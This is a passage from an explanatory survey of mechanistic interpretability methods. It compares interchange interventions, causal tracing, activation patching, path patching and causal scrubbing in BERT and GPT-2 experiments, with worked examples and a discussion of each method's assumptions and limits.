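Random effects are easy to rule out, though. The largest subset covers less than 4% of the dataset, and its examples involve only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. Geiger and colleagues interpret this to mean that the subset is a coherent area of meaning. It might equally mean that the site represents the relation only for certain families of nouns, and that BERT has no general variable like *lexrel* there. They conclude only that BERT "at least partially" embeds the algorithm.

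They also point out that the result does not rule out a better match. BERT might store the relation at different sites for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, and the search for subsets was not exhaustive.

### A tree of intermediate results

The 2020 paper acknowledged that the method lacked a formal basis. The 2021 study provided one by connecting the method to existing work on causal abstraction. It also set out a three-step procedure: formulate an algorithm, search for an alignment, and test the alignment with swaps.

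Geiger and colleagues turned to a harder inference dataset, MQNLI, whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers. One example pairs "every baker eats no bread" with "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A fine-tuned BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy on the test set, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, reached 46.3%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the procedure that generated the labels. That procedure works up a tree, first comparing the corresponding words of the two sentences, then using the results to compare phrases such as "angry baker" and "baker", and so on up to the whole sentences.

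They tested one node of the tree at a time, using an algorithm that kept only that node as an intermediate variable. For each node and each candidate site, they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They then drew a graph with the examples as points, connecting two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted result. A clique in this graph, meaning a set of points that are all connected to one another, is a set of inputs on which the algorithm abstracts the network. They measured success by the size of the largest clique.

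If every example in a set has the same value for the variable, the algorithm predicts that swaps will change nothing, so a site with no influence would pass this measure. Geiger and colleagues therefore required at least one "impactful" pair, for which the swap changes the algorithm's output. This requirement is minimal, since all the other pairs in the set may still be uninformative.

For almost all nodes, they found sizeable sets in BERT and much smaller ones in the LSTM. The relation between the two object phrases, for instance, best matched a site in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective of the first sentence's object. Probes for this relation succeeded at nearly every site examined, but swaps worked at only a few.

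The comparison with the LSTM makes it more credible that the match is related to BERT's success at the task. But the evidence covers each variable separately, on its own set of examples, so it doesn't establish that BERT computes the whole tree for any one sentence pair. The researchers also selected the examples after seeing the results of the swaps. Without an independent description of which inputs belong to a set, we can't predict whether the algorithm will hold for a new input.

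### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, replaced the search for subsets with a simple percentage. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* states it in general form. With Out for the part of a result that contains the output, and in the notation used above, it is

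IIA(H, L, (Π, π)) = E_i∼P [ 1[ Out(τ(Solve(L_i))) = Out(Solve(H_ω(i))) ] ]

To compute the score, one draws an interchange intervention i from a distribution P, performs it on the network, and performs the matching one on the algorithm. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and E is its average over draws. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swaps change nothing, so the score is how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer without any intervention.

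The difference between the two kinds of agreement is visible in a very small network from the 2022 paper. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, where True counts as 1 and False as 0. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This happens only when both inputs are True, so its outputs are always correct. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs in separate variables and then combines them. The alignment matches one variable with each neuron.

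When (False, True) is the base and (True, False) is the source, copying h₁ corresponds to setting both of the algorithm's variables to True, so the algorithm returns True. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and answers False. Each variable in the algorithm holds only one input, but each neuron also carries a little of the other, and the network needs these small contributions to get past the threshold. Ordinary tests cannot reveal this, because no input produces this combination of hidden values.

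The four possible inputs form 16 ordered pairs, which makes 32 swaps for the two neurons. Six give the wrong result, so the score is 81.25%. However, the algorithm predicts False for 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered False would score 75%. Among the eight swaps that should change the output, this network gives the predicted answer in only four. A score is hard to judge unless the researcher also reports how often a network could agree with the algorithm by default. One remedy is to count only the swaps that should change the output, much as the 2021 study did with its impactful pairs.

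The same paper also uses swaps for training, with the algorithm's output as the target. One training step raised this network's score to 100% without changing its answers to ordinary inputs.

### How much a high accuracy establishes

The score has a clear meaning when the researcher tests every pair of base and source and the accuracy is 100%. The algorithm with that one intermediate variable is then a causal abstraction of the network, as Geiger and colleagues note in the 2022 paper. Testing every pair is possible for shapes or truth values, but there are too many pairs of sentences, so researchers test a sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all have the predicted result, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. It may still be above zero, and the failures may be concentrated in a rare kind of input that the sample missed.

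Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) write in *PLOT* that high accuracy supports the proposed match on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. Their method looks for sites where swaps change the network's output in the same way that swapping a variable changes the algorithm's output. It then combines the best sites into what they call an intervention handle, which specifies which parts of the network to modify and how strongly.

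Such a handle can reproduce the effect of changing a variable without giving the researcher a way to read the variable's value from the network. It may also scale the change up or down, so the modified state may be one that the network never produces on any input. An exact abstraction requires a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's values. Chang and colleagues do guard against another source of inflated scores by choosing sites and strengths on one set of input pairs and reporting accuracy on a separate set. Otherwise, the search could pick sites and strengths that only happened to work on the test pairs. This risk is greater when researchers may also transform the activations before swapping them, because they then have many more alignments to choose from.

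The standard score also compares only outputs, whereas an exact abstraction of an algorithm with several steps requires all the intermediate variables to take the right values after an intervention, including those between the swapped variable and the output. The score depends on the distribution of swaps, so an average over common inputs can hide a small class on which the algorithm always fails. Geiger and colleagues present interchange intervention accuracy as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction, and mention an alternative that uses the largest discrepancy instead of the average. The worst case may be more relevant if someone wants to use the algorithm to predict a model's behaviour where errors are dangerous.

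More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network. The handmade network for hierarchical equality also has a simpler exact abstraction, which computes "first pair equal" as an intermediate step and then computes the output directly from that result and the remaining shapes. An algorithm that just lists the right answer for each input, with no intermediate variables, is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. These descriptions are compatible, but some give more detail about the network's inner workings, so a perfect score for a detailed algorithm is a stronger result than the same score for a coarse one.

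A low score is evidence against the alignment tested, but the network may still follow the algorithm at other sites, or at sites that vary with the input, as the 2020 study acknowledged for BERT.

Researchers have not agreed on which formal standard a good explanation should meet. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) describe several closely related definitions, including abstraction by interchange interventions, and find no consensus on when each is appropriate. They add a stricter definition, under which the algorithm and the network must respond alike to interventions and each mechanism of the algorithm must also correspond to a particular part of the network's computation. They leave for future work how often the usual examples of causal abstraction would meet this standard.

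## How the three methods translate into one another

An interchange intervention has a base input, a source input and a set of variables whose values are copied from the source run into the base run. Causal tracing has the same three parts under different names, and it fits the formal definition of an interchange intervention if the embeddings are treated as the model's inputs.

### Causal tracing in the notation of interchange interventions

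Let s = (e₁, …, e_T) be the embeddings of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Let ε be a noise vector that is random at the subject's tokens and zero everywhere else. The procedure of Meng and colleagues then has these parts:

- The source is s, the clean prompt.
- The base is b = s + ε, the same prompt with a noisy subject.
- The site is a single state of the residual stream, h(i, l).

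The clean value of the state is IntInv(M, ⟨s⟩, ⟨{h(i, l)}⟩). Running the model on b with the state held at this value gives the probability P\*, clean h(i, l)[o]. The indirect effect is this probability minus the probability of o in an ordinary run on b.

The embeddings have to be the inputs because the definition requires both base and source to be inputs of the causal model. If the inputs were tokens, b would not qualify. Because the vocabulary is finite, random noise will practically never turn one token's embedding into exactly that of another, so no text produces b. Treating embeddings as inputs also means they can't be sites, since the definition doesn't allow input variables to be copied. Restoring one clean embedding is then a run on a less noisy base.

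Comparing the model with an algorithm is harder, because an alignment has to translate the network's inputs into inputs of the algorithm. The clean embeddings translate into "Space Needle", but the noisy ones do not stand for any landmark, so the algorithm gives no prediction for the corrupted run. One could add a value such as "unknown subject" to the algorithm, with a rule for handling it. Meng and colleagues did not need this because they compared the patched output only with the clean answer.

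Their experiment with frozen MLPs also fits the definition. It is an interchange intervention with two sources, one of which is the base itself:

IntInv(M, ⟨s, b⟩, ⟨{h(i, l)}, {m(i, k) : k > l}⟩)

The restored state comes from the clean prompt, and the later MLP outputs at that token come from the noisy prompt, which is the base. Keeping those outputs at their base values makes a difference because the MLPs would otherwise recompute them from the restored state.

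The table compares the three methods, with activation patching in its usual form of copying clean activations into a corrupted run.

| | Causal tracing | Activation patching between prompts | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The prompt with noise on its subject | A corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in" | Any input |
| Source | The same prompt without noise | A clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Any other input, or several |
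| Site | One state, or the MLP or attention outputs of adjacent layers | Any activation, such as a head's output | The neurons matched to a variable of the algorithm |
| Expected output | The clean answer, if the site matters | The clean answer, if the site matters | Whatever the algorithm returns after the same swap |
| Score | Rise in the probability of the clean answer | Rise in probability or logit difference, often as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs | Share of swaps that give the predicted output |

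*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar table but calls the base the "destination". It warns that "source" and "destination" also have an unrelated meaning in descriptions of attention. The table includes zero ablation and mean ablation, which overwrite an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Neither has a source input, so neither is an interchange intervention.

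### With and without an algorithm

The main difference left in the table is the expected output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such experiments, divides causal claims about networks into two classes according to this difference. In the first, the explanation is a separate high-level model. The second, which includes activation patching, path patching and causal tracing, consists of claims that some component, path or circuit supports a behaviour of the network. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, words the distinction more cautiously, saying that patching and tracing use a closely related operation "without necessarily assuming a complete high-level causal model".

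As with the pairs of shapes, a researcher who looks only for the source's answer can miss an effect. Suppose a site in an IOI model records only whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. In the base, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second name is repeated. In the source, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", the first name is repeated. After the swap, the model should treat "Mary" as the repeated name and answer "John", rather than the source's answer, "Bob".

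Measuring only the probability of "Bob", the source's answer, would show no effect, although the swap did what the algorithm predicts.

One can also describe ordinary patching as a test of a very simple algorithm, which stores the answer in a single variable and then outputs it. If the patched site held that variable, every swap would produce the source's answer. Swaps usually recover that answer only partially, which means that the site holds only some of the relevant information or that other parts of the model still supply the old answer. The advantage of tracing is that researchers can begin before they have a more detailed algorithm to test.

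### Mediation as a chain of three variables

Geiger and colleagues derive mediation analysis from interchange interventions. Write Y(x) for the output on input x, and Y(x, Z ← x′) for the output on x when the mediator Z has the value it takes on x′. For a change of input from x to x′, they define the three effects as follows:

Total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

Direct effect = Y(x′) − Y(x, Z ← x′)

Indirect effect = Y(x′) − Y(x′, Z ← x)

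These definitions differ slightly from those of Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues. To measure the indirect effect, they start from the old input, give the mediator its new value, and compare the result, Y(x, Z ← x′), with Y(x). The version above starts from the new input and returns the mediator to its old value. In the pronoun example, this means running the prompt with "man", giving a neuron its value from "nurse", and measuring how much of the change disappears.

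If all effects are plain differences, Geiger and colleagues' indirect effect equals the total effect minus the direct effect in the older sense. The two versions of the indirect effect agree in a linear model but can differ in a transformer, so a reported indirect effect is ambiguous without its formula.

To connect mediation with causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues reduce the network to three variables. X is the whole input, Z is a chosen set of neurons, and Y is the output. They absorb all the other neurons into the mechanisms that compute these three. If the result is a chain,

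X → Z → Y

with no separate arrow from X to Y, then Z completely mediates the effect of the input on the output. Returning Z to its old value undoes the whole change, so the indirect effect equals the total effect.

Finding complete mediation for some pairs of prompts does not show that the network as a whole forms a chain. A set of neurons may carry the whole effect of changing "nurse" to "man" while other information in the prompt reaches the output by a different route, which this change does not affect.

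The residual stream after a given layer, taken at all positions together, mediates the input's entire effect on the output because nothing can bypass it. A single attention head rarely does, because the residual stream carries information around it. The causal chain from input to Z to output also doesn't specify what the intermediate variable Z represents. A researcher needs only this kind of high-level model to ask how much of an effect passes through a site.

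### Path patching

Patching a component can affect everything after it. With path patching, a researcher limits the effect to chosen routes between a sender, whose value comes from the source, and one or more receivers. Wang and colleagues start by saving activations from both prompts and then run the model on the base twice:

1. In one run, they set the sender to its source value and freeze the other attention heads at their base values. They record the values that the receivers would take under these conditions.
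2. In a final run, they leave the sender alone, set only the receivers to the recorded values, and measure the output.

Freezing the other attention heads blocks every route through them, but routes through MLPs stay open because the MLPs are recomputed. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, Wang and colleagues use the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, this is a recursive interchange intervention, which fixes variables to the values they take while another interchange intervention is in force. With sender H, frozen variables F and a single receiver R outside F, the two steps are

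i = IntInv(M, ⟨s, b⟩, ⟨H, F⟩)

j = Proj_R(Solve(M_b∘i))

where M_b∘i is the model running on the base under intervention i. The final run is on the base with j in force. The first line has the same form as the intervention with frozen MLPs, which also takes some values from the source and others from the base.

A small made-up network shows what each step does. The sender computes A = x, a middle unit computes B = 2A, the receiver computes C = A + B, and the output is Y = A + B + C. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 2.

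| Run | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Base, with A from the source (ordinary patch) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Base, with A from the source and B frozen | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Base, with C set to the recorded 4 (path patch) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The ordinary patch raises the output by 6, but only 1 of this comes through the direct path from A to C and on to the output. The last run is necessary because the output in the row above, 8, still includes A's contribution that bypasses C. Geiger and colleagues point out that simpler versions of path patching freeze nothing. In this example, B would rise to 4 in the recording run and C to 6. Setting C to 6 in the final run would give an output of 9, an effect of 3, because the measurement would also include the route from A through B to C.

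Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases in which patching whole components gives the same result. In the first, component A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or cancels the signal. Path patching can distinguish the two because it finds a direct connection from A to C only in the second.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general way to state claims about localisation and test them on real models. Path patching can also find components that ordinary patching misses. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name mover heads when they patched whole heads in GPT-2 small and corrupted only the second mention of the subject. They concluded that finding the complete IOI circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

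### Resample ablation and causal scrubbing

In resample ablation, a researcher replaces an activation in a clean run with its value from another input and checks whether performance drops. This is an interchange intervention with the clean prompt as its base, but Geiger and colleagues discuss it with zero and mean ablation because researchers interpret it in the same way. Their high-level model for ablations has an input, an output and a binary variable that records only whether the site has been ablated, so it doesn't matter in this model which value replaced the original. In an interchange analysis, the prediction depends on what the replacement value means.

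Causal scrubbing builds a test of a whole explanation out of such replacements. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by an AI safety organisation, describes them as "behavior-preserving resampling ablations". The researcher proposes an algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. The procedure then works backwards from the output and replaces the inputs to each component:

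- If the explanation treats a connection as irrelevant, its value comes from a random input.
- If the explanation treats a connection as relevant, its value comes from a random input on which the matching variable of the algorithm has the required value.

In the task with pairs of shapes, if the original input begins with two triangles, the neurons for "first pair equal" could take their values from an input that begins with two squares, since the variable is True for both. If the explanation is correct, such replacements should not harm performance, and the score is the share of performance that remains. The post applies the method to a small language model's ability to continue repeated text, and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

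Causal scrubbing uses different swaps from the interchange analysis of the 2020 and 2021 studies. As Geiger and colleagues note, it never intervenes on the algorithm, which serves only to select the source inputs. A researcher using causal scrubbing therefore predicts only that the output will stay the same, while one testing interchange interventions can also predict how the output should change, as in the swap that turned one False answer into True.

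This restriction allows an uninformative explanation to pass. If an explanation treats every detail of the input as relevant to every component, a component's value can be replaced only with its value on an identical input, so no replacement changes anything. A good score is therefore informative only if the explanation leaves out a substantial part of what the network could be doing.

### Disputes over the names

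Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. They acknowledge that other papers use "activation patching" more broadly, some for ablations and some for arbitrary changes to activations. Their own classification is not entirely consistent. They count the work of Meng and colleagues as mediation analysis, which they express through interchange interventions, but they also list causal tracing as an ablation that adds random noise to activations.

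Causal tracing combines an ablation, which adds noise to the embeddings, with an interchange, which restores a clean state. If we treat the tokens as the inputs, we can describe a trace as two interventions on the clean prompt, one that damages the embeddings and one that resets a later state. Calling the whole procedure a noise ablation leaves out the restoration, which gives each site its score.

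Other researchers distinguish the names by the direction of the swap. In their table, Heimersheim and Nanda list "causal tracing" as another name for copying clean activations into a corrupted run, and "resample ablation" as another name for the reverse. They note that "causal tracing" also has a narrower use, for the method with Gaussian noise, and recommend avoiding the term because it is ambiguous.

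Researchers have not settled on any of these proposals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) still give all three names as synonyms. The second paper copies clean activations into corrupted runs and describes the aim as finding components that are "causally necessary", but according to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching in that direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

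Two other uses of "activation patching" fall outside the formal definition altogether:

- Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, apply the name to four steering methods. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding, subtracting or scaling vectors in its activations, usually without a value copied from a second run. Their "patch" is a repair that should stop a model from complying with a harmful request.
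- *Weight Patching* (2026) uses "cross-model activation patching" for copying activations from a specialised model into the base model it is compared with, while both process the same input. The two runs differ in their weights, whereas an interchange intervention compares two inputs to one model.

Confusing these methods with steering has the most serious consequences. Geiger and colleagues argue that a successful interchange analysis gives a researcher some control over the model, but that controlling a model does not show how it reasons. Suppose an activation has the same value on every input. Copying it between runs changes nothing, so the model cannot be using it to distinguish inputs. Setting it to a value that no input produces may still change the output dramatically. If a paper reports that change as a result of "activation patching", readers could think it has found a place where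 the model stores information about its input.

### What Zhang and Nanda standardised

The paper most often cited for the practice of activation patching is by Zhang and Nanda, released in 2023 and published at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. They observed that each study tended to corrupt prompts and score results in its own way, and they worried that published findings might depend on these choices. They believed theirs was the first systematic study of the question.

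Their common framework is the procedure with a clean, a corrupted and a patched run. They define the patching effect as the difference in performance between the patched and corrupted runs, and leave the measure of performance open. Within this framework, they test three choices:

- **Corruption.** They compare Gaussian noising, as in causal tracing, with symmetric token replacement, which exchanges the key tokens for similar ones of equal length.
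- **Metric.** They mainly compare probability with logit difference.
- **Window.** They compare restoring several adjacent layers at once with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects.

The experiments cover factual recall, indirect object identification (IOI), basic arithmetic, completing Python documentation and choosing a number greater than a given one. Zhang and Nanda use the new settings to re-examine the original explanation of factual recall. They find that the corruption method, the metric and the choice between single layers and windows can all affect the results. They recommend token replacement, logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows of several layers.

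Zhang and Nanda describe the intervention as a procedure, without formally defining it or giving a causal model or algorithm to compare the network with. The formal definition by Geiger and colleagues specifies what a swap is for any network and any pair of inputs, but it leaves open which pairs to use and how to score a partial recovery. Zhang and Nanda give advice on those questions, based on particular models and tasks.

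They also note that they tested only decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, with up to 6 billion parameters. They copied clean activations into corrupted runs and left the opposite direction to future work. They say their evidence that noise pushes a model into abnormal states is tentative. Their recommendations are therefore well supported for one direction of patching in fairly small models, and extending them to other settings is a matter of judgement.

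### Assumptions common to all three methods

*Agentic Large Language Models* credits activation patching with allowing "definitive causal claims". This is reasonable for the swap itself, since nothing else differs between the patched run and the unpatched one. To get from there to a claim about where and how the model normally computes its answer, researchers rely on five further assumptions:

1. **The inputs differ only in what matters.** A swap can only reveal components that respond to the difference between base and source. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task", and accordingly uses one set of prompts that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content.

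2. **Patched states are normal for the model.** A copied activation comes from a real run, but it enters a run in which everything else belongs to another input. The model may never produce that combination by itself, and its response may reveal little about ordinary processing. In causal tracing, the base is already abnormal before the researcher restores anything.

3. **Effects can be separated.** A score for one component suggests that it makes a contribution of its own. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the indirect effect measured by patching also contains interaction effects, which depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, these interactions hide some components and exaggerate the importance of others. They are negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between the clean and the patched activation.

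4. **The site is a real unit.** Researchers swap heads, layers and neurons because the architecture divides the network that way, but the model need not organise information along the same lines. Geiger and colleagues expect concepts to be spread over many neurons, each of which helps to represent several of them. Swapping a whole vector then changes more than the intended variable, and swapping one neuron changes only a fraction of it.

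5. **An effect marks a location.** A site can have a large effect because the model computes something there, or because the result of an earlier computation passes through it. An activation copied from a clean run already reflects clean values in all the layers before it. *Weight Patching* therefore uses activation patching only to trace where a signal flows once the model has written it, and swaps weights between models to look for its origin.

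## Noise or a second prompt as the source of contrast

Researchers can create the contrast between two runs by adding noise to a prompt's key tokens (Gaussian noising) or by replacing them, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum" (symmetric token replacement). Strong noise obscures almost everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark, whereas replacement preserves whatever the two subjects have in common. A component that represents only "this is a landmark" could therefore have a large effect under noise and almost none under replacement, without either experiment being wrong.

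Replacement also introduces a rival answer, such as "Rome" with the Colosseum prompt, while noise usually favours no particular answer. For example, in experiments on indirect object identification (IOI), Zhang and Nanda found that GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 0.48 on clean prompts. This fell to 0.13 when they added noise to the second mention of the subject, and to 0.03 when they replaced that mention with the other name.

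### A peak that nearly disappears

To compare the methods on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time. They used their 145 pairs of prompts for both methods, so differences in the facts cannot explain differences in the results. For replacement, they used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted version of its partner. The two subjects in a pair were sometimes only loosely similar, as in a pair about which continent the Schreckhorn, a Swiss mountain, and Afghanistan are in.

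The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Zhang and Nanda found a clearer peak with noise whether they scored the runs by probability or by logit difference, and they found the same in GPT-2 large.

This weakens the evidence that the middle-layer MLPs are decisive for recalling a fact, but it doesn't show that recall happens elsewhere. When the rest of the run concerns the Colosseum, the restored MLP outputs have to outweigh whatever favours "Rome" in the model. Under noise they may have much less to outweigh. The replacement result could mean that the MLPs contribute less than the noise experiments suggested, or that their contribution is harder to detect against a competing answer. Park and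 Jo's traces of newer models also used noise, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

Meng and colleagues tested whether their traces depended on the kind of noise. In one variation, they also corrupted the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller but remained concentrated at the last subject token, which helps rule out the possibility that the peak simply marked the end of the corrupted part of the prompt. Another variation drew the noise from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and a third drew it from a uniform distribution within three standard deviations. Both produced smaller effects than the original noise, but these were still large enough to trace. All these variations use noise, so they do not show that the pattern would remain if natural prompts were used instead.

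### Different attention heads

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, the second mention of the subject. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", replacement changes the second "John" to "Mary". The result is still a valid IOI sentence, but the right answer is now "John". For the noise experiment, they kept the words unchanged and added noise to the embedding of S2. They then restored each head's clean output in turn, at all positions.

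| Corruption | Score | Heads whose restoration helped | Heads whose restoration hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. When heads are scored by logit difference, the two lists differ only in head 3.0, a duplicate token head that appears under noise. For this task, the corruption method matters more when heads are scored by probability. The noise list then omits S-inhibition head 8.10 and head 9.9, the only name mover in the table.

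The entry for head 0.10 looks like an error, because this is also a duplicate token head and restoring it should help the model, but under noise restoring it appears to do harm. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's attention to S1 had largely disappeared in the noisy run. They suggest that noise affects early layers most strongly. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

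### Evidence that noise disturbs the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that part of the gap between the methods arises because noise pushes the model into states it doesn't normally occupy, called out-of-distribution states. They looked for signs of this in the name mover heads.

On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After replacement, they did the same with the two names exchanged. After noise, they gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the first mention of the subject. Zhang and Nanda take this split as a sign that noise disrupts the heads as well as removing information.

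By itself, though, the split is weak evidence. If the noise hides which name occurs twice, we would expect even working name movers to divide their attention between the names, because they would have no information about which one to favor.

Zhang and Nanda's second, more informative experiment restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads. These heads largely determine where the name movers attend, so restoring them should give the name movers the information they lack. The result was measured on a scale where 0 is the logit difference of the corrupted run and 1 is that of the clean run. Restoring the heads brought the score to 1.04, a full recovery, when the input had been corrupted by replacement, but only to 0.49 when it had been corrupted by noise. The name movers' attention returned almost to normal with replacement but not with noise.

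If noise had only removed the signal about the repeated name, restoring that signal should have worked in both cases. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also causes other corrupted information to reach the name movers. Tokens in this model can't affect earlier positions, so the states at "Mary" and the first "John", which precede S2, are identical in the clean and noisy runs. Any other corrupted information must therefore come from S2 or the positions after it.

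### Results on other tasks

The contrast between noise and replacement is less consistent on the other tasks that Zhang and Nanda studied. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and any two digits above 45 are correct. When they replaced the 45 with 01, they detected heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4 by logit difference, and the first four agree with earlier work that used more elaborate methods. With noise, they missed 6.9 and 8.11 and detected five heads that they had not found with replacement, three of which had negative effects.

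They describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, but their table shows more agreement than this. With logit difference as the metric, heads 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4 appear under both methods. However, the plots for noise were so irregular that they showed little localisation.

Another task uses a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. The prompt contains a Python function and the beginning of its documentation, and the model has to supply the name of the next argument. Zhang and Nanda either replaced this name in the function definition with a random word or added noise to it. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which copy the name to the end of the prompt, appeared with every combination of corruption method and score, usually with the largest effects. With noise and logit difference, they also detected many other heads, including four with negative effects. With noise and probability, they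 detected only 3.0 and 3.6, as with replacement. In this task, both corruption methods find the most important components, and the choice between them mainly affects how many doubtful ones also appear.

Zhang and Nanda tested arithmetic by giving GPT-J two solved problems followed by a third to complete. They corrupted the two numbers in the third problem and restored one MLP at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times more concentrated with replacement than with noise. For multiplication, the two methods gave very similar results. Noise therefore does not always exaggerate a peak, and Zhang and Nanda decline to call the results from noise illusory or overly inflated.

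They recommend replacement wherever possible, and noise when there is no similar token or the lengths do not match. The S-inhibition experiment and the misleading result for head 0.10 support this advice. However, a difference between the two maps doesn't show that the noisy one is wrong, because the methods remove different information and so test different things. If a component stands out under both, as 3.0 and 3.6 do in the Python task, the finding is less likely to depend on the kind of corruption.

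### Which token to corrupt

When a prompt has several key tokens, which of them is corrupted can matter more than whether the corruption uses noise or replacement. Corrupting S2 in the IOI task revealed at most one of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the indirect object and the first mention of the subject, leaving S2 unchanged. With replacement, this gives a prompt such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to".

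They now detected all three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, in five of six combinations of corruption and score. With replacement scored by probability, they detected only 9.9. With logit difference, they also detected both negative name movers. But the S-inhibition heads, which had been prominent before, did not appear in any of the six lists.

The roles of the heads explain most of this. When only S2 changes, both names are still in the prompt, but the model lacks information about which one is repeated. The S-inhibition heads carry that information, so restoring them has a large effect. When the first two names change, "Mary" no longer occurs in the prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head might direct the name movers to the right position, but they would copy "Alice" from it. Only a component whose output already contains "Mary" can restore the original answer.

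A researcher who used only one of these corruptions would describe a different circuit depending on which one they chose. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend trying several tokens when the task allows it. The experiment also shows that a natural-looking corrupted prompt may no longer pose the original task. The sentence about Alice, Bob and John is ordinary English, but it has no repeated name to rule out.

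### Natural prompts and mixed states

Using a second prompt instead of noise ensures that the clean and corrupted runs are both normal for the model, but the patched run mixes the two and may not be normal.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that some swaps of this kind must lead outside the normal range. Their simplest case is a vector with two coordinates. Suppose that all the vectors a model naturally produces for some class of inputs lie within a circle with centre c and radius r. Take two of them from the edge of the circle:

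source = c + (r, 0)

base = c + (0, r)

A researcher copies the first coordinate of the source into the base. The patched vector is c + (r, r), which is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the centre. It lies outside the circle, although each of its coordinates comes from a natural vector.

In general, a set of natural vectors contains the outcome of every possible coordinate swap only if it includes every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. For any choice of one such value per coordinate, some vector in the set has the chosen first value, another has the chosen second value, and so on. Copying the second value into the first of these vectors, then the third value into the result, and so on, produces a vector with all the chosen values. If every swap stays within the set, this vector must also belong to it. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight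 line between any two of its members, it must be a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

Activations in a trained network are unlikely to form such a box, because their coordinates are usually correlated. But the theorem guarantees only that some swap will leave the natural set. It doesn't establish how many will, and two vectors near the centre of the circle can exchange coordinates and stay inside it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a single vector that a researcher replaces as a whole, since the new vector comes from a real run. In that case it applies to the states at all positions taken together, because the researcher has replaced only some of them. Choosing prompts that differ in only one word should reduce the mismatch but can't remove it entirely.

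Grant and colleagues also measured how far interventions moved the states of real models. They examined three methods:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with a small number of features
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find the directions within an activation that researchers then swap between inputs

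For each method, they measured how far the points in the set of natural states would have to move to match the set of modified states. All three methods produced larger distances than those between samples of natural states. Only DAS copies values from a second input, so the other two results are less relevant to activation patching in the strict sense.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

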